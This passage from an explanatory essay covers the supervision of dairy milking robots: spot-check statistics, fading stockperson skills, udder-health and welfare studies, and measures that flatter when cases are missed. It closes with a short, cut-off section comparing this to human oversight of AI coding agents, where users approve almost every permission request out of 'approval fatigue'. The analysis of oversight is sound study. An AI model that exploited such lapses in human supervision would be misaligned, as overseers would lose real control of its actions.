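The calculation assumes that each check gives a new, independent chance of finding a missed case, but repeated checks of the same cow are not fully independent. If she is healthy today, she will probably be healthy tomorrow, so a second check adds little. Her readings may also regularly cause errors in the software, which checking other cows will not reveal, however often it is done.

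A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent checks that repeated ones are worth:

effective checks = total checks ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of checks per cow and *r* is the correlation between checks of the same cow, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always give the same result. Suppose a farmer checks 60 cows five times each and finds no missed case. If *r* is 0, the 300 checks count as 300 independent checks, and the limit is 1%. If *r* is 0.5, they count as only 100, and the limit is 3%. If *r* is 1, they count as 60, and the limit is back at 5%.

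A farmer with 60 cows could examine all the unflagged ones in one day and know, apart from errors in the examination, how many cases the robot was missing that day. To learn how the robot performs over time, the farmer should space the checks weeks apart, because old cases clear up and new ones appear. Farms with the same robot, software and settings could pool their results to include more cows. They should still compare each farm's figures, since a faulty sensor on one farm might not show up in the average.

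## Learning the supervisor's job and keeping the old skills

An unflagged check depends on the person's ability to notice a slightly swollen quarter or a few clots in the milk. Farmers used to practise this at every milking. A farmer who buys a robot loses most of that practice and has to learn a new job at the same time, often with nobody to teach it.

### The first months and years

In an article for other farmers, Ian Gallacher reports that the first robot on his Oregon dairy farm, bought in 2017, stopped 108 times in its first month. That is about 25 stops a week, compared with NSW DPI's target of fewer than two stop alarms a week. After a year, repairs and maintenance for the robot, two traffic gates and the barn-floor scrapers had cost a six-figure sum.

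The hard part was finding the fault. A robot combines computers, sensors, vacuum, air, water and cleaning chemicals, and the error on the screen is often only the last in a chain. A farmer in Idaho with another brand of robot told Gallacher that technicians kept replacing expensive parts when the real cause was a "cheese block somewhere". It took that farmer and his herdsman years to become good robot technicians themselves. These are two farmers' recollections, so 108 stops may be far from typical, but the similar story from Idaho suggests that Gallacher did not simply buy a bad machine.

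Cows seem to learn to work with milking robots faster than people do. Lage, Marques and colleagues surveyed 27 farms with at least seven robots each for *Farmers' Perceptions on Implementing Automatic Milking Systems in Large USA Dairies* (2024). Two thirds gave their cows no training beforehand, and 62% said heifers got used to the robot in four to seven days. Employees had no training before the change on 85% of the farms, yet only 19% of respondents thought the staff had found it difficult to adapt. The respondents were owners and herd managers, and the employees might have answered differently. Half the respondents wished they had known more about routine maintenance, and 46% wanted more software training.

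The effect on income takes longer to appear. *Profitability on dairy farms with automatic milking systems* (Hansen, Herje and Hova, 2019) used the accounts of more than a thousand Norwegian farms to compare robot farms with similar conventional ones. Robots became more profitable only above 35 to 40 cows, and any gain took about four years to show.

Learning the job probably accounts for only part of those four years, because much else changes in the same period. Hansen and Jervell point out in *Change Management in Dairy Farming* that some Norwegian farms introduce robots, loose housing (barns where the cows walk freely) and joint farming with neighbours at the same time. Farms also grow. Stræte and colleagues report that 36 Norwegian farms with new or renovated barns, 26 of which had robots, raised their average milk quota by 79% between the year before the investment and the fourth year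 after it. A farm that is still filling its barn will earn less from its robot, however well the farmer runs it.

### Which skills get more practice

The robot changes how often a farmer uses each skill.

| Skill | Practice with a robot |
|---|---|
| Reading data and setting alert limits | Daily, and new to many farmers |
| Managing cow traffic and feed | Daily |
| Finding and repairing faults | Frequent at first, rarer once the robot runs well |
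| Seeing from a cow's behaviour that she is ill | As much as the farmer makes time for |
| Inspecting milk and udders by hand | Occasional, mostly on flagged cows |
| Attaching the cups | Almost none |

Most of the Swedish owners Lundström and Lindblom surveyed agreed, at least partly, that the robot required more computer experience than they had expected. About half wanted more help using the data, but fewer than 30% discussed the robot's settings with their production adviser. Norwegian farmers told Stræte and colleagues that they had to work more systematically, and one couple now always carries pen and paper in the barn. Stræte and colleagues also noticed that farmers had little reason to explore the data further once the robot had given them the flexible day they bought it for.

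Managing cow traffic means getting each cow to the robot often enough without a queue, mainly through feeding. This can require farmers to change old habits. One Norwegian farm used to have its cows calve together in autumn to make summers quieter. With the robot, it had high cell counts and concluded that it had to spread milk production evenly over the year.

Farmers also pick up knowledge that nobody could have taught them in advance. During an interview with Lundström and Lindblom, one farmer stopped talking because she could hear that the robot had a problem, and said her husband couldn't hear it. Another farmer began washing the outside of the cups with washing-up liquid as well as hot water, and reported no new cases of mastitis afterwards. The detergent may not have been the cause, but farmers who experiment like this learn how their own robot and herd behave.

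Meanwhile, the farmer gets much less practice at inspecting udders. Someone who milks 60 cows twice a day in a parlour has 43,800 chances a year to look at an udder and its first milk. The farmers in Buma's Dutch study checked fewer than one alert every two days, or about 160 a year. The Bavarian farmers' ten minutes a day in the barn would allow at most about 1,100 checks a year, which is 2.5% of the chances in the parlour. A parlour milker surely misses many of those chances, so the real loss is smaller, but it must still be large.

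Farmers with milking robots also handle a biased sample of cows. Of the 15 flagged cows that the farmers in Buma's study checked, 12 had clinical or subclinical mastitis. A farmer who mainly handles sick cows has fewer healthy udders to compare a doubtful one with.

### The stockperson's eye

The stockperson's eye is farmers' name for the learned ability to see from a cow's look and behaviour that something is wrong. A milking robot measures every cow several times a day, yet of the 154 Swedish owners with experience of milking both with and without robots, almost 70% told Lundström and Lindblom that a robot farm needs this skill more, at least to some extent. Only a few percent said it needs the skill less. In her later doctoral thesis, *Care in digital farming* (2022), Lundström concludes more cautiously that the need is "at least as great" after robots arrive.

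One farmer said the robot works well for anyone who wants to be "half a day too late all the time". A sick cow stops coming to be milked or fed, so the robot has no new readings until somebody fetches her. Half a day is a fair estimate, since staff on most of the farms surveyed by Lage and colleagues waited 7 to 11 hours before fetching a cow in early lactation and 12 to 16 hours for a cow later in lactation.

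A parlour has a similar delay, however, because a cow who falls ill after the morning milking may go unnoticed until the evening one, about 12 hours later. She then has to walk past a person, whether she wants to be milked or not, whereas on a robot farm she appears on the list of overdue cows and the farmer has to go and look at her. The robot need not add much delay if the farmer does this promptly and recognises what is wrong, but the delay grows if the farmer sends her into the robot and waits for its readings.

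Some sensors also work between milkings. Most of the large American dairies used activity and rumination data, usually to detect disease as well as to time breeding. Cows ruminate, or chew the cud, less when they are ill. These readings shorten the delay, but a person still has to examine the cow because, as another Swedish farmer said, data cannot give her general condition.

Farmers disagree about whether they can spot a sick cow sooner from the robot's data or by looking at her. One farmer interviewed by Lundström and Lindblom said the robot's lists often revealed a disease before the cow was really ill. Others thought that by the time the robot identified a sick cow, someone walking through the herd should already have found her. Both views may be right for the farmers' own herds, since farms differ in their sensors and in how closely people watch the cows.

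### Seeing the cow through a screen

This skill depends on a bond between farmers and cows, and social scientists have debated whether robots weaken it. The British geographers Lewis Holloway and Christopher Bear have studied the question for years with colleagues including Deborah Butler. In earlier work cited by Lundström and Lindblom, the group described cows as "hiding" in the technology and wrote that good stock-keeping increasingly means interpreting data at a distance.

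Between 2010 and 2012 the group studied 20 British farms, half of them with robots. Holloway and Bear, in *Bovine and human becomings in histories of dairy technologies*, quote a farmer whose staff begin the day with five computer reports and then follow standard procedures. They suggest that the system partly automates the farmer's work as well as the milking. A Dutch developer of robots recalled farmers asking, "do you see the cow between all that iron?" Someone who learns the job by working from reports may become very good at following them without ever learning to judge a cow they don't list.

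Many farmers with robots say the opposite. Two brothers told Holloway and Bear that they now knew their cows better, because they saw the whole animal and "not just that little triangle that you see in the milking parlour". A milker standing in the parlour pit sees mostly udders and hind legs. In the barn, a farmer can watch how a cow walks, eats, lies down and gets on with the others. The brothers had expected to miss problems but found them sooner, because they could check the list of overdue cows to see which ones to visit. A Swedish farmer also reported spending much more time on the animals than before.

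In the Norwegian interviews, however, farmers generally spent as long in the barn as before, about six hours a day on average, but had more animals. Each cow may have received less attention, unless the new barn saved a lot of other work. Lage and colleagues also mention an Australian study in which farmers interacted less with their cows after switching to robots.

The two sides are partly describing different skills. A farmer can become better at judging a cow by her walk while getting worse at feeling a hard quarter or noticing watery milk. Watching the cows is also optional, which milking never was. Holloway and Bear write that robots permit new routines of observation for those who choose them. A farmer who enjoys cows will probably adopt these routines, but one who is short of time or prefers the computer can go for days without looking closely at a healthy-looking cow.

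### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job partly because people do it unreliably, but they rely on people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over needs more skill than usual because something has gone wrong. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may be out of practice when they have to take over.

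Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand. They rely on skills that their successors will never get the chance to learn. She suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Unlike the operators in Bainbridge's examples, a farmer rarely takes over the milking when a robot stops, and 42% of the large American dairies no longer used a parlour at all. The farmer has to get the robot working again, which takes repair skills that milking in a parlour hardly taught. The stops provide practice in those skills. Gallacher's first month was terrible for the cows, but Gallacher learned to find faults. A robot that meets NSW DPI's target stops about 100 times a year at most, for many different reasons. A particular fault may come up only once a year, and by the next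 time the farmer may have forgotten how to fix it. So Bainbridge's point about reliable systems applies well to repairs.

Her argument applies even more directly to finding sick cows. A person has to find the cases the robot doesn't flag. Many of these are mild, and finding them takes close inspection, which farmers who use robots now seldom practise.

The remedy is easier in a barn than in most control rooms, though. Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A farmer can inspect a cow at almost any time, in a few minutes and without risk to the rest of the herd, so the skill will fade only if nobody makes time for it.

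It is still unclear whether farmers' ability to spot sick cows does fade. The surveys and interviews described here recorded farmers' opinions and did not test that ability. Lage and colleagues found that 88% of respondents thought sick cows had become easier to detect, but they also cite a Canadian survey in which about 60% of dairy producers misjudged or did not know how their own milk yield and cell counts had changed. If farmers can be wrong about figures they have on record, they can easily be wrong about their own skill. A farmer who becomes worse at seeing mild mastitis will find fewer cases and may conclude that the herd is healthier.

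A proper test would have farmers and a vet examine the same cows, before the farmers install a robot and then once a year, and compare the results with those of farmers who keep their parlours. In an ordinary group of 50 cows, fewer than two would have visibly abnormal milk, so the researchers would have to add known cases.

### People who never milked in a parlour

The Swedish survey shows how much robot farming still depends on Bainbridge's first generation. Most of the owners had milked conventionally before, so they could judge what the robot had taken away. Half were over 50, and as these owners retire, more robots will pass to people who have never milked in a parlour.

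These newcomers may have some advantages. They learn to read the data and the cows together, with no old habits to unlearn, and almost 90% of the Swedish owners said the robot's data had taught them more about individual cows. But at the rate found in Bavaria, a beginner in a 60-cow parlour would see about two cows with visibly abnormal milk at each milking and could ask a more experienced milker about them, whereas a beginner on a robot farm sees such cows only by going to look for them. One Swedish farmer said "not everyone has" the stockperson's eye, and Lundström and Lindblom add that people without it will not feel the lack of it.

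Advisers may lack experience too. Some Swedish farmers complained that they paid 900 kronor an hour for advice from young advisers who had so little experience that the farmers ended up teaching them. Someone who has mostly seen a farm's data may find it hard to tell when the data are wrong.

Hired staff need broader skills than milkers used to. One Swedish farmer said that employees on a robot farm make more decisions themselves and so need much more basic knowledge than someone standing in a milking pit. About three quarters of the American respondents wanted staff with initiative and an interest in learning the software, and slightly more wanted people calm and respectful with cows. Only two mentioned anything like self-motivation or the mechanical ability to fix robots, perhaps because large dairies can call a dealer who arrives within hours.

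Relief workers have the least chance to learn, which helps explain why so many Finnish farmers worried about leaving the robot to them. A Norwegian farmer expected the robot to make it easier to find a substitute, but it led to many phone calls instead. A relief worker who covers a farm for the 26 days a year of the Finnish holiday entitlement will, on average, see a fault that occurs there once a month less than once a year. Relief workers who serve several farms get more practice overall, but the robots, settings and cows differ from farm to farm. Those who also work in parlours may well be better at inspecting udders than the farmers they replace.

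### How farms keep the skills alive

Dairy farming has already had to preserve one skill, spotting infected milk, through a change of machinery. Holloway and Bear report that 90% of British herds were milked by hand in 1939, while machines milked 85% by 1961. A person milking by hand saw and felt every squirt, but a machine could draw infected milk without anyone noticing. In a BBC discussion published in 1944, the vet N. Barron therefore advised farmers to draw some milk from each quarter into a strip cup, a small cup for inspecting the first milk, before attaching the machine. The check was a deliberate addition to the new routine, and parlour milkers still make it today, partly because it was tied to a job that someone had to do anyway.

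A robot farm has no such job at every milking, but fetching overdue cows is a natural time to feel an udder or watch a cow walk. Farmers can also visit the barn before looking at the computer. A Swedish farmer described a foreign adviser who began each visit with about an hour alone in the barn, noting how many cows were lying down or chewing the cud and what their coats and manure looked like. He opened the data only afterwards, so the figures did not influence what he noticed. The Swedish advisory organisation Växa also runs courses in reading cows' behaviour, though Lundström and Lindblom argue that interpreting the signals still takes experience with cows.

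Some farms keep a parlour alongside their robots. Of the 15 American respondents who explained why they still used theirs, 60% milked sick or recently calved cows there. A new employee could learn a lot in a parlour full of cows that need close attention, although the farms did not keep them for training. Keeping a parlour takes money and work, and one farm gave its parlour up after a few weeks because the upkeep was too much. One British agricultural college ran a robot and a parlour side by side, partly for teaching, which spares each farm the expense of keeping a parlour for training.

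Checking unflagged cows can also serve as practice, but a beginner would find few sick ones. At the rate in Bavaria, ten random checks a week among unflagged cows would turn up about one clinical case every ten weeks, while ten flagged cows would include one or two. A farm could give a beginner a list of flagged and unflagged cows without saying which are which, then compare the beginner's findings with those of an experienced person or a milk test. The beginner would see both healthy and sick udders and learn quickly from mistakes.

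For repairs, Gallacher passes on a neighbour's advice to trace what each part does while the robot is milking normally. When the farm bought its second robot in 2020, it had the supplier include three years of round-the-clock phone support and label every part, so that the person in the barn could find a valve that a technician named over the phone. Gallacher also wants manufacturers to compile a step-by-step repair guide from the faults that technicians solve in each region. The guide would especially help relief workers, who could look up faults they had never seen.

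## Judging the result by the health and welfare of the cows

Farmers can misjudge how well they supervise a robot, so the health of their cows is a better test than their opinion. Udder health has usually declined slightly after farms switched to robots, though less so in recent years. Cows do not seem to find a robot more stressful than a parlour, and on highly automated farms they are less wary of people. Lameness seems to depend more on the barn than on how the cows are milked.

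### Cell counts after the switch

*Robotic milking and milk quality*, by de Koning, Slaghuis and van der Vorst, reported a small but statistically significant rise in cell counts on early robot farms in the Netherlands, Germany and Denmark. Counts were highest in the first six months and then fell slightly. In a 2011 review, Hovinen and Pyörälä concluded that udder health tends to suffer when a farm changes to robots, although some small studies showed that good management could keep udders healthy.

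Bart van den Borne of Wageningen University & Research and his student Niek van Grinsven examined whether this had changed over the years. As van Drie (2021) reports in *Uiergezondheid op robotbedrijven in de lift*, they used Dutch milk-recording results from 2007 to 2019, when 150 to 350 farms a year switched to robots. They followed each farm from a year before the switch to a year after it, and compared it with farms that milked in a parlour. The comparison amounts to a subtraction:

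effect of the switch = change on farms that switched − change on farms with a parlour

Suppose the average cell count rises from 190,000 to 230,000 on farms that switch and falls from 200,000 to 190,000 on the others. The estimated effect of switching is 40,000 − (−10,000) = 50,000 cells per millilitre. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a hot summer.

| Measure | First years of the study | Last years of the study |
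|---|---|---|
| Rise in the herd's cell count after the switch | 50,000–60,000 | About 20,000 |
| Share of cows with a newly raised count, compared with parlour farms | More than 3 percentage points higher | More than 2 percentage points higher |

A rise of 20,000 is modest, since it would take a herd from 165,000 to 185,000, far below the EU limit of 400,000. But the share of cows with a newly raised count improved much less. Van den Borne suspects this is because many farmers cull cows with high counts in the months before the switch. Culling lowers the herd's average, but it may not prevent new infections.

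The difference seems to persist beyond the first year. From May 2016 to April 2017, 73 Dutch farms with robots averaged 189,900 cells per millilitre in the tank, while 189 farms with parlours averaged 162,500. The robot farms also had 75 new cases of subclinical mastitis per 100 cows a year, compared with 58 on the parlour farms.

### Why some robot herds do worse

Infection can spread more easily through a robot because more cows share the same cups. Van den Borne told van Drie that at most ten cows are milked after an infected cow at the same place in a parlour, while fifty may follow her in a robot. Clean equipment therefore matters more with a robot, as does the disinfectant it sprays on the teats after milking.

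In 2008, veterinary students visited 135 Dutch robot farms and watched ten milkings on each. The robots' disinfectant spray missed 16% of teats completely, and on 13 farms it missed every teat the students inspected. Herds with poorer spray coverage had more cows with newly raised cell counts. A robot can evidently keep milking even when one of its jobs fails at every visit. Johan Grolleman, a Dutch milking specialist, advises farmers to use a coloured spray so that they can see it on the udders during their rounds.

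Long gaps between milkings are another risk. André de Leeuw of DeLaval recommends milking 70% of cows at intervals of six to ten hours, and warns farmers not to leave a cow with a high cell count unmilked for fourteen hours. The manufacturers credit the improvement since 2007 partly to faster, more regular attachment of the cups and better advice for new owners. This explanation is plausible, though the manufacturers have an interest in giving it.

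Grolleman puts more weight on the farmer. He says that if one farmer's herd has high cell counts and another's has low counts but a lot of mastitis, swapping the farmers would swap the problems. This is an adviser's untested impression, but it fits the large differences between farms with the same equipment.

### Higher counts without more infections

A raised cell count in milk usually indicates inflammation, but sampling technique can also raise it. *Milking System Changeover and Effects Thereof on the Occurrence of Intramammary Infections* (2025) describes a German farm that replaced its parlour with four robots in May 2023. Veterinarians took milk from each udder quarter of 138 cows six times over five weeks, counted the cells and cultured the bacteria.

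The average cell count per udder quarter rose from 11,940 two days before the changeover to 60,117 eight days after it. Before the changeover, the vets had sampled the cows just before a regular milking. Afterwards, they sampled them in the old parlour, however recently the robot had milked them. Milk left in the udder soon after a milking contains more cells, so the researchers think the timing of the sampling probably caused the rise. The cell count in the tank supports this explanation, since it stayed between 95,000 and 165,000 in the two and a half weeks after the changeover.

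New infections did not increase. They were lowest eight days after the changeover, in 11% of quarters, compared with 24% two days before it. Over the whole period, the researchers found no difference between the rates before and after (p = 0.988). If the changeover had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 98.8% of the time, but the p-value does not show how large an effect the study could have missed.

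The researchers conclude that the changeover did not harm udder health. They may be right for this farm and these weeks, but the study had no comparison herd, and its last samples came only 22 days after the changeover, while counts on the early farms were highest over six months. The study found 558 new infections, about one for every quarter sampled, but most involved bacteria that seldom make a cow ill. A change in the rarer, more dangerous infections could easily go unnoticed among them.

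### Is the robot stressful?

Researchers usually measure a cow's stress by her heart rate, her stepping and kicking, or the hormone cortisol in her blood, milk or saliva. In 2002, Hopster and colleagues compared the stress of cows milked by a robot with that of cows milked in a parlour, and other researchers have made similar comparisons.

*Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany* (Lavrijsen-Kromwijk, Demba and colleagues, 2024) reports that the earlier studies found no significant difference between the two ways of milking. *Minimally Invasive Markers of Stress and Production Parameters in Dairy Cows* (Jerram, Van Winden and Fowkes, 2020) cites some studies that found higher cortisol in robot barns where gates partly controlled the cows' movements. Even in those barns, cortisol was low compared with the levels in cows under real stress. The gates or the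 access to feed may have contributed more to the difference than the robot did.

Jerram and colleagues followed a farm in Sussex, England, that installed two robots in February 2018. They measured cortisol in the saliva of ten cows six weeks before and six weeks after the change. It fell in the cows that were not lame but did not change significantly in the lame ones. More than half the herd was at least slightly lame, so if the ten cows were typical, the encouraging result may come from fewer than five animals.

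The stress hormone cortisol builds up in hair as the hair grows, so a sample reflects levels over several weeks. In twelve cows, hair cortisol was higher six months after the switch to robotic milking than before it, but had fallen again by ten months. The high reading followed the hottest month, so the weather may explain it. All the cows switched together, so no group remained in the parlour to show the effect of the season alone.

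The herd's other results were mixed. Cell counts fell from 223,000 to 157,000 and daily yield rose from 33 to 36.5 kilograms per cow, but 46% of cows were moderately or severely lame before the change and 49% after it, compared with about 28% nationally. A farmer who judged the herd only by its milk would have seen a clear success and missed the lameness.

### Lameness and behaviour

Lavrijsen-Kromwijk and colleagues compared 32 German farms between October 2023 and April 2024. They gave each farm up to two points for automating each of four jobs: milking, feeding, removing dung and spreading bedding. An assessor scored the cows with Welfare Quality, a European protocol that relies mainly on examining the animals. Its scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 is best.

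| Average score | Little or no automation (10 farms) | Some automation (10 farms) | High automation (12 farms) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.6 | 0.790 |
| Relationship with people | 56.9 | 70.6 | 74.6 | 0.015 |
| Emotional state | 48.9 | 51.1 | 69.4 | Below 0.001 |

Cows on highly automated farms let the assessor come closer before they moved away. They also seemed calmer and more content, but the assessor had to judge this from their body language. The same person assessed every farm and could see how automated it was, so expectations may have influenced the result, though the distance at which a cow moves away is harder to misjudge.

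Health scores did not differ between farms with milking robots (41.4) and farms with parlours (40.8). The share of cows with more than about 400,000 somatic cells per millilitre of milk was also similar, at 14.4% with robots and 13.2% with parlours.

None of the assessed cows on the highly automated farms were severely lame, but severe lameness was rare on all the farms, averaging 0.6%. The researchers credit soft, clean bedding and frequent dung removal. Their explanation is plausible, because cows that lie comfortably rest their feet more, and only the highly automated farms had bedding robots. However, farms with automatic dung removal did no better on this measure than the others, and the result gives little reason to credit the milking robot.

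### How much choice does a cow have?

A cow in a parlour herd has to get up when people come for her, and may stand in a crowded yard until her turn. A robot lets her rest, eat and go to be milked at times that suit her better. Lavrijsen-Kromwijk and colleagues think this freedom helps explain the better emotional scores, and cite farmers who described their herds as relaxed and "chilled out" after the change.

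They also cite an earlier study in which cows became less fearful of people after farms installed a milking robot, even though farmers spent less time with the herd. People in a parlour barn often approach cows to drive them somewhere. On a robot farm, people more often walk slowly through the herd to look at the animals, so cows may have less reason to avoid them.

This freedom is limited because the robot turns away cows who come too soon and people fetch those who come too late. Jerram and colleagues note that guided traffic increases the number of milkings but leaves cows less able to behave naturally. None of the German farms offered pasture, so they all lost points for behaviour. A cow who chooses her milking time has more control than one milked in a parlour, but the farmer still decides where she can go.

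### Stressed farmers and lame cows

Unhealthy cows may also affect the people who look after them. King, Matson and DeVries (2021) studied 28 robotic milking farms in Ontario, Canada, for *Connecting farmer mental health with cow health and welfare on dairy farms*. They examined at least 30 cows per farm for lameness and asked farmers to complete standard questionnaires on stress, anxiety, depression and resilience (the ability to cope with hardship).

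Farmers with more severely lame cows reported more stress and anxiety. King and colleagues based their estimate on the logarithm of the lameness rate:

difference in stress score = 2.89 × ln(percentage severely lame + 1)

A farmer with 10% of cows severely lame, the highest rate in the study, would score about 7 points higher on a 40-point scale than a farmer with none. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 13 points, so the link could be trivial or large. The same difference in lameness is associated with an anxiety score about 3.5 points higher on a 21-point scale.

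The other results do not consistently link healthier cows to better mental health in farmers. Lameness had no clear link with depression. Depression was higher in farmers who worked mostly alone, fed their cows without automation or had milk with less protein. Resilience was higher on farms with higher cell counts, which mean worse udder health. Resilient farmers may worry less about a high count, or the link may be a coincidence. The researchers tested 15 possible factors against each of four scores and accepted links with a p-value of up to 0.10. About six of those 60 tests would pass by chance even if nothing were related.

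Severe lameness might stress farmers because lame cows are painful to watch, cost money and often need fetching to the robot. Stress might also cause lameness, if an exhausted farmer puts off cleaning the barn or trimming hooves. Or a third factor, such as debt or a shortage of labour, might cause both. King and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell these explanations apart, because they surveyed each farmer only once. Every farm had a robot, so the study also cannot show whether robots make either problem better or worse.

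*Farmer welfare and animal welfare* (Hansen and Østerås, 2019) used a much larger sample of 914 Norwegian dairy farms, 54% of which had robots. It combined farmers' survey answers with a welfare index calculated from each herd's records on udder health, hooves, fertility, deaths, calves and other matters. Farmers with greater well-being and less stress tended to have herds with a higher index.

The strength of this link depends heavily on the statistical model. Hansen (2021), in slides with the same title, gives coefficients of 0.35 for well-being and −0.23 for stress, but the correlations between individual answers and the welfare index are much weaker. Optimism about the future has the strongest correlation, at 0.13, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation between herds. Having often been stressed by work has a correlation of −0.04, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

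Combining several survey answers can reveal a link that each one measures poorly, so the model may be right. But Hansen describes reaching its final form by trial and error, which makes it easier to find a pattern that fits one set of data by chance. A second model, for which a computer first selected the survey questions, gave similar coefficients, but it used the same farms, so a new sample would be a better test.

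In the Norwegian data, farms that had expanded, with newer barns and higher production, tended to have a higher welfare index, and their farmers were more optimistic and more satisfied with their income. A good new barn could therefore be a common cause, improving the lives of both farmer and cows without either affecting the other.

Researchers could run two trials to test whether lameness in cows makes farmers stressed and whether farmers' stress makes lameness worse. In one, they could help a randomly chosen half of a group of farms to treat and prevent lameness, then see whether those farmers became less stressed. In the other, they could provide relief workers to some farmers and check whether the cows' feet improved. The relief workers would have to stay out of hoof care, because otherwise any improvement might come from the extra labor rather than from the farmer being rested.

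### What else changes with the robot

Farms usually change other things when they install a milking robot. On the German changeover farm, the cows got a new ration and up to six kilograms of concentrate a day in the robot. Staff had previously cleaned the beds while the cows were away at milking, but now had to work around them. If udder health had changed, nobody could have said whether the robot, the feed or the bedding was responsible. Farms that also build a new barn change even more.

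Herd size is another confounder, a factor that could make robot and parlour farms differ even if the robots had no effect. Among the 135 Dutch robot farms, those with more robots had more cows with newly raised cell counts. A farmer with a large herd may have less time for each cow. If farms expand when they buy robots, some of the harm people attribute to the robots may come from the larger herd.

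Farmers who buy robots may also differ from their neighbours before they switch. The farms in Van den Borne's study that switched to robots often had slightly lower cell counts than parlour farms beforehand. Comparing each farm with its own past accounts for stable differences like this, but not for farmers culling problem cows just before the switch. Culling can make the herd look unusually healthy at the start, so a return to its normal level looks like harm from the robot. It can also leave fewer infected cows to spread disease afterwards, which would hide harm.

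The kind of farmer who buys a robot may also change over time. *Incidence and duration of increased somatic cell count* found that robots in Swedish herds were associated with fewer new cases of raised cell counts in 2009 but more in 2011. The robots are unlikely to have become so much worse in two years, and the researchers suggest that a different group of farms had adopted them by then. The Dutch improvement since 2007 could likewise reflect different buyers, as well as better robots, better advice or more culling.

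National trends are even harder to interpret. Dutch bulk cell counts fell from 2002 to 2018 and then rose, steeply in 2022, as Fabri, Scherpenzeel and colleagues report in *Explaining trends in bulk milk somatic cell count from dairy herds*. A summary in the trade journal International Animal Health links the gradual rise to milking robots, older cows and larger herds, and the jump in 2022 partly to higher milk prices and a change in diagnostic standards. Higher prices give farmers more reason to keep a cow with a high count, and a change in laboratory method can raise counts without any cow becoming ill.

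A fairer comparison would match farms that built a barn for robots with farms that built one for a new parlour, as van Dooren and colleagues did when they studied farmers' sleep. Measurements should begin well over a year before the change, ahead of any culling, and continue for several years. This would separate the effects of the robot from those of the new barn, though not from those of the kind of farmer who prefers a robot.

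### When missed cases look like good health

A farm's record of clinical mastitis contains only the cases that somebody found:

recorded cases = real cases × share of cases found

Suppose two herds each have 30 cases of illness a year. If one farmer finds 80% of them and the other finds 50%, they record 24 and 15 cases. The second herd looks much healthier only because its farmer missed more sick cows.

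A milking robot is supposed to alert the farmer to sick cows, so when its sensors miss a case, or the farmer skips the alert, the case can be missing from the health record too. The specialists who proposed separate kinds of alert in 2021 thought this helped explain why robot farms had reported less clinical mastitis than conventional ones. They pointed to the seven Dutch farms where farmers had not found 74% of the flagged cases. Any organisation that uses the same system to detect failures and to count them risks undercounting them.

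Robot farms do not always report less mastitis. In the Dutch study of 2016–17, farmers on 73 robot farms and 189 parlour farms recorded almost the same number of clinical cases, and also judged how severe each case was.

| Clinical mastitis per 100 cows a year | Robot farms | Parlour farms |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| Share judged severe | 32.6% | 22.9% |
| Severe cases (calculated) | 8.8 | 6.3 |
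| Mild and moderate cases (calculated) | 18.2 | 21.3 |

The calculated figures are approximate because the shares are averages across farms. The robot herds had a higher number of severe cases as well as a higher share. Missing more mild cases would, alone, have raised only the share. Some mild cases may have become severe before anyone noticed them, the robot herds may have had more serious infections, or the two groups of farmers may have judged severity differently.

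Equal recorded rates can therefore hide a real difference. As a hypothetical example, if the parlour farmers found 80% of their cases and the robot farmers found 60%, the real rates would be about 35 and 45 cases per 100 cows. Parlour farmers miss cases too, and only a third of the parlour farms in the study checked the first milk of every cow.

On the 135 robot farms visited in 2008, farmers who made extra checks of the robot reported about 45% more clinical mastitis than those who did not, after allowing for other factors. Those who had watched it milking reported about a third more. Checking is unlikely to cause mastitis, but farmers with more sick cows may check more often, or checking may help farmers find more cases. If checking does find more cases, a manager who rewarded low mastitis figures would be rewarding farmers for checking less.

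Antibiotic use has the same weakness as a measure. Van Drie reports a comparison by Jason Deng of Utrecht University that found the same level of antibiotic use on 42 robot farms as on 254 parlour farms. This is reassuring about overuse, but the figures leave out cases that farmers did not find and so did not treat. The robot farms also gave more injections and fewer treatments directly into the udder, perhaps because udder treatment is harder in a robot than in a parlour.

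### Measures that don't depend on the alerts

To judge supervision fairly, a farm needs some measures that do not improve when people overlook sick cows.

| Measure | Does it look better if people miss sick cows? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded clinical cases | Yes | Depends on who looks, and how often |
| Antibiotic use | Yes | Also depends on treatment policy |
| Share of recorded cases that are severe | No, it usually looks worse | Farmers judge severity differently |
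| Laboratory cell count of each cow | No | Misses short illnesses between tests |
| Bacterial culture of randomly chosen cows | No | Costly, and often finds harmless bacteria |
| Lameness scored by a trained visitor | No | Covers one day, and assessors differ |
| Deaths | No | Many causes, and farmers may cull sick cows first |

The laboratory cell count is probably the most useful of these for udder health. The robot has no part in the measurement, and an infection it misses keeps the count high rather than going unrecorded. Farmers should look at newly raised counts as well as the herd's average, because the average is easier to improve by culling.

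They should also look at how long counts stay high. Bonestroo proposes that a cow with chronic subclinical mastitis will not recover once her count has been high for four weeks, and that chronic mastitis matters more for costs than clinical mastitis. The claim about recovery is probably too absolute. But a growing number of cows with high counts at two monthly tests in a row suggests that infections are lasting too long, even if the farmer has recorded few clinical cases.

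Lameness needs its own check, because a robot can accurately measure the milk of a cow that can hardly walk. A hoof trimmer or vet could score a random group of cows every few months without first seeing the robot's data. On the Sussex farm, this kind of scoring revealed the problem that better yields and lower cell counts would have hidden.

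## How far an AI agent resembles a milking robot

Dairy researchers can examine the cows to see what a robot missed. People who supervise AI agents seldom have such a direct check, and research on how these supervisors work is much newer. The most detailed evidence concerns Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports that its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Much of the other evidence also comes from Anthropic, so it needs the same caution as Lely's studies of its own alerts.

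### Approving almost everything

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Users granted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company attributes these high rates to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

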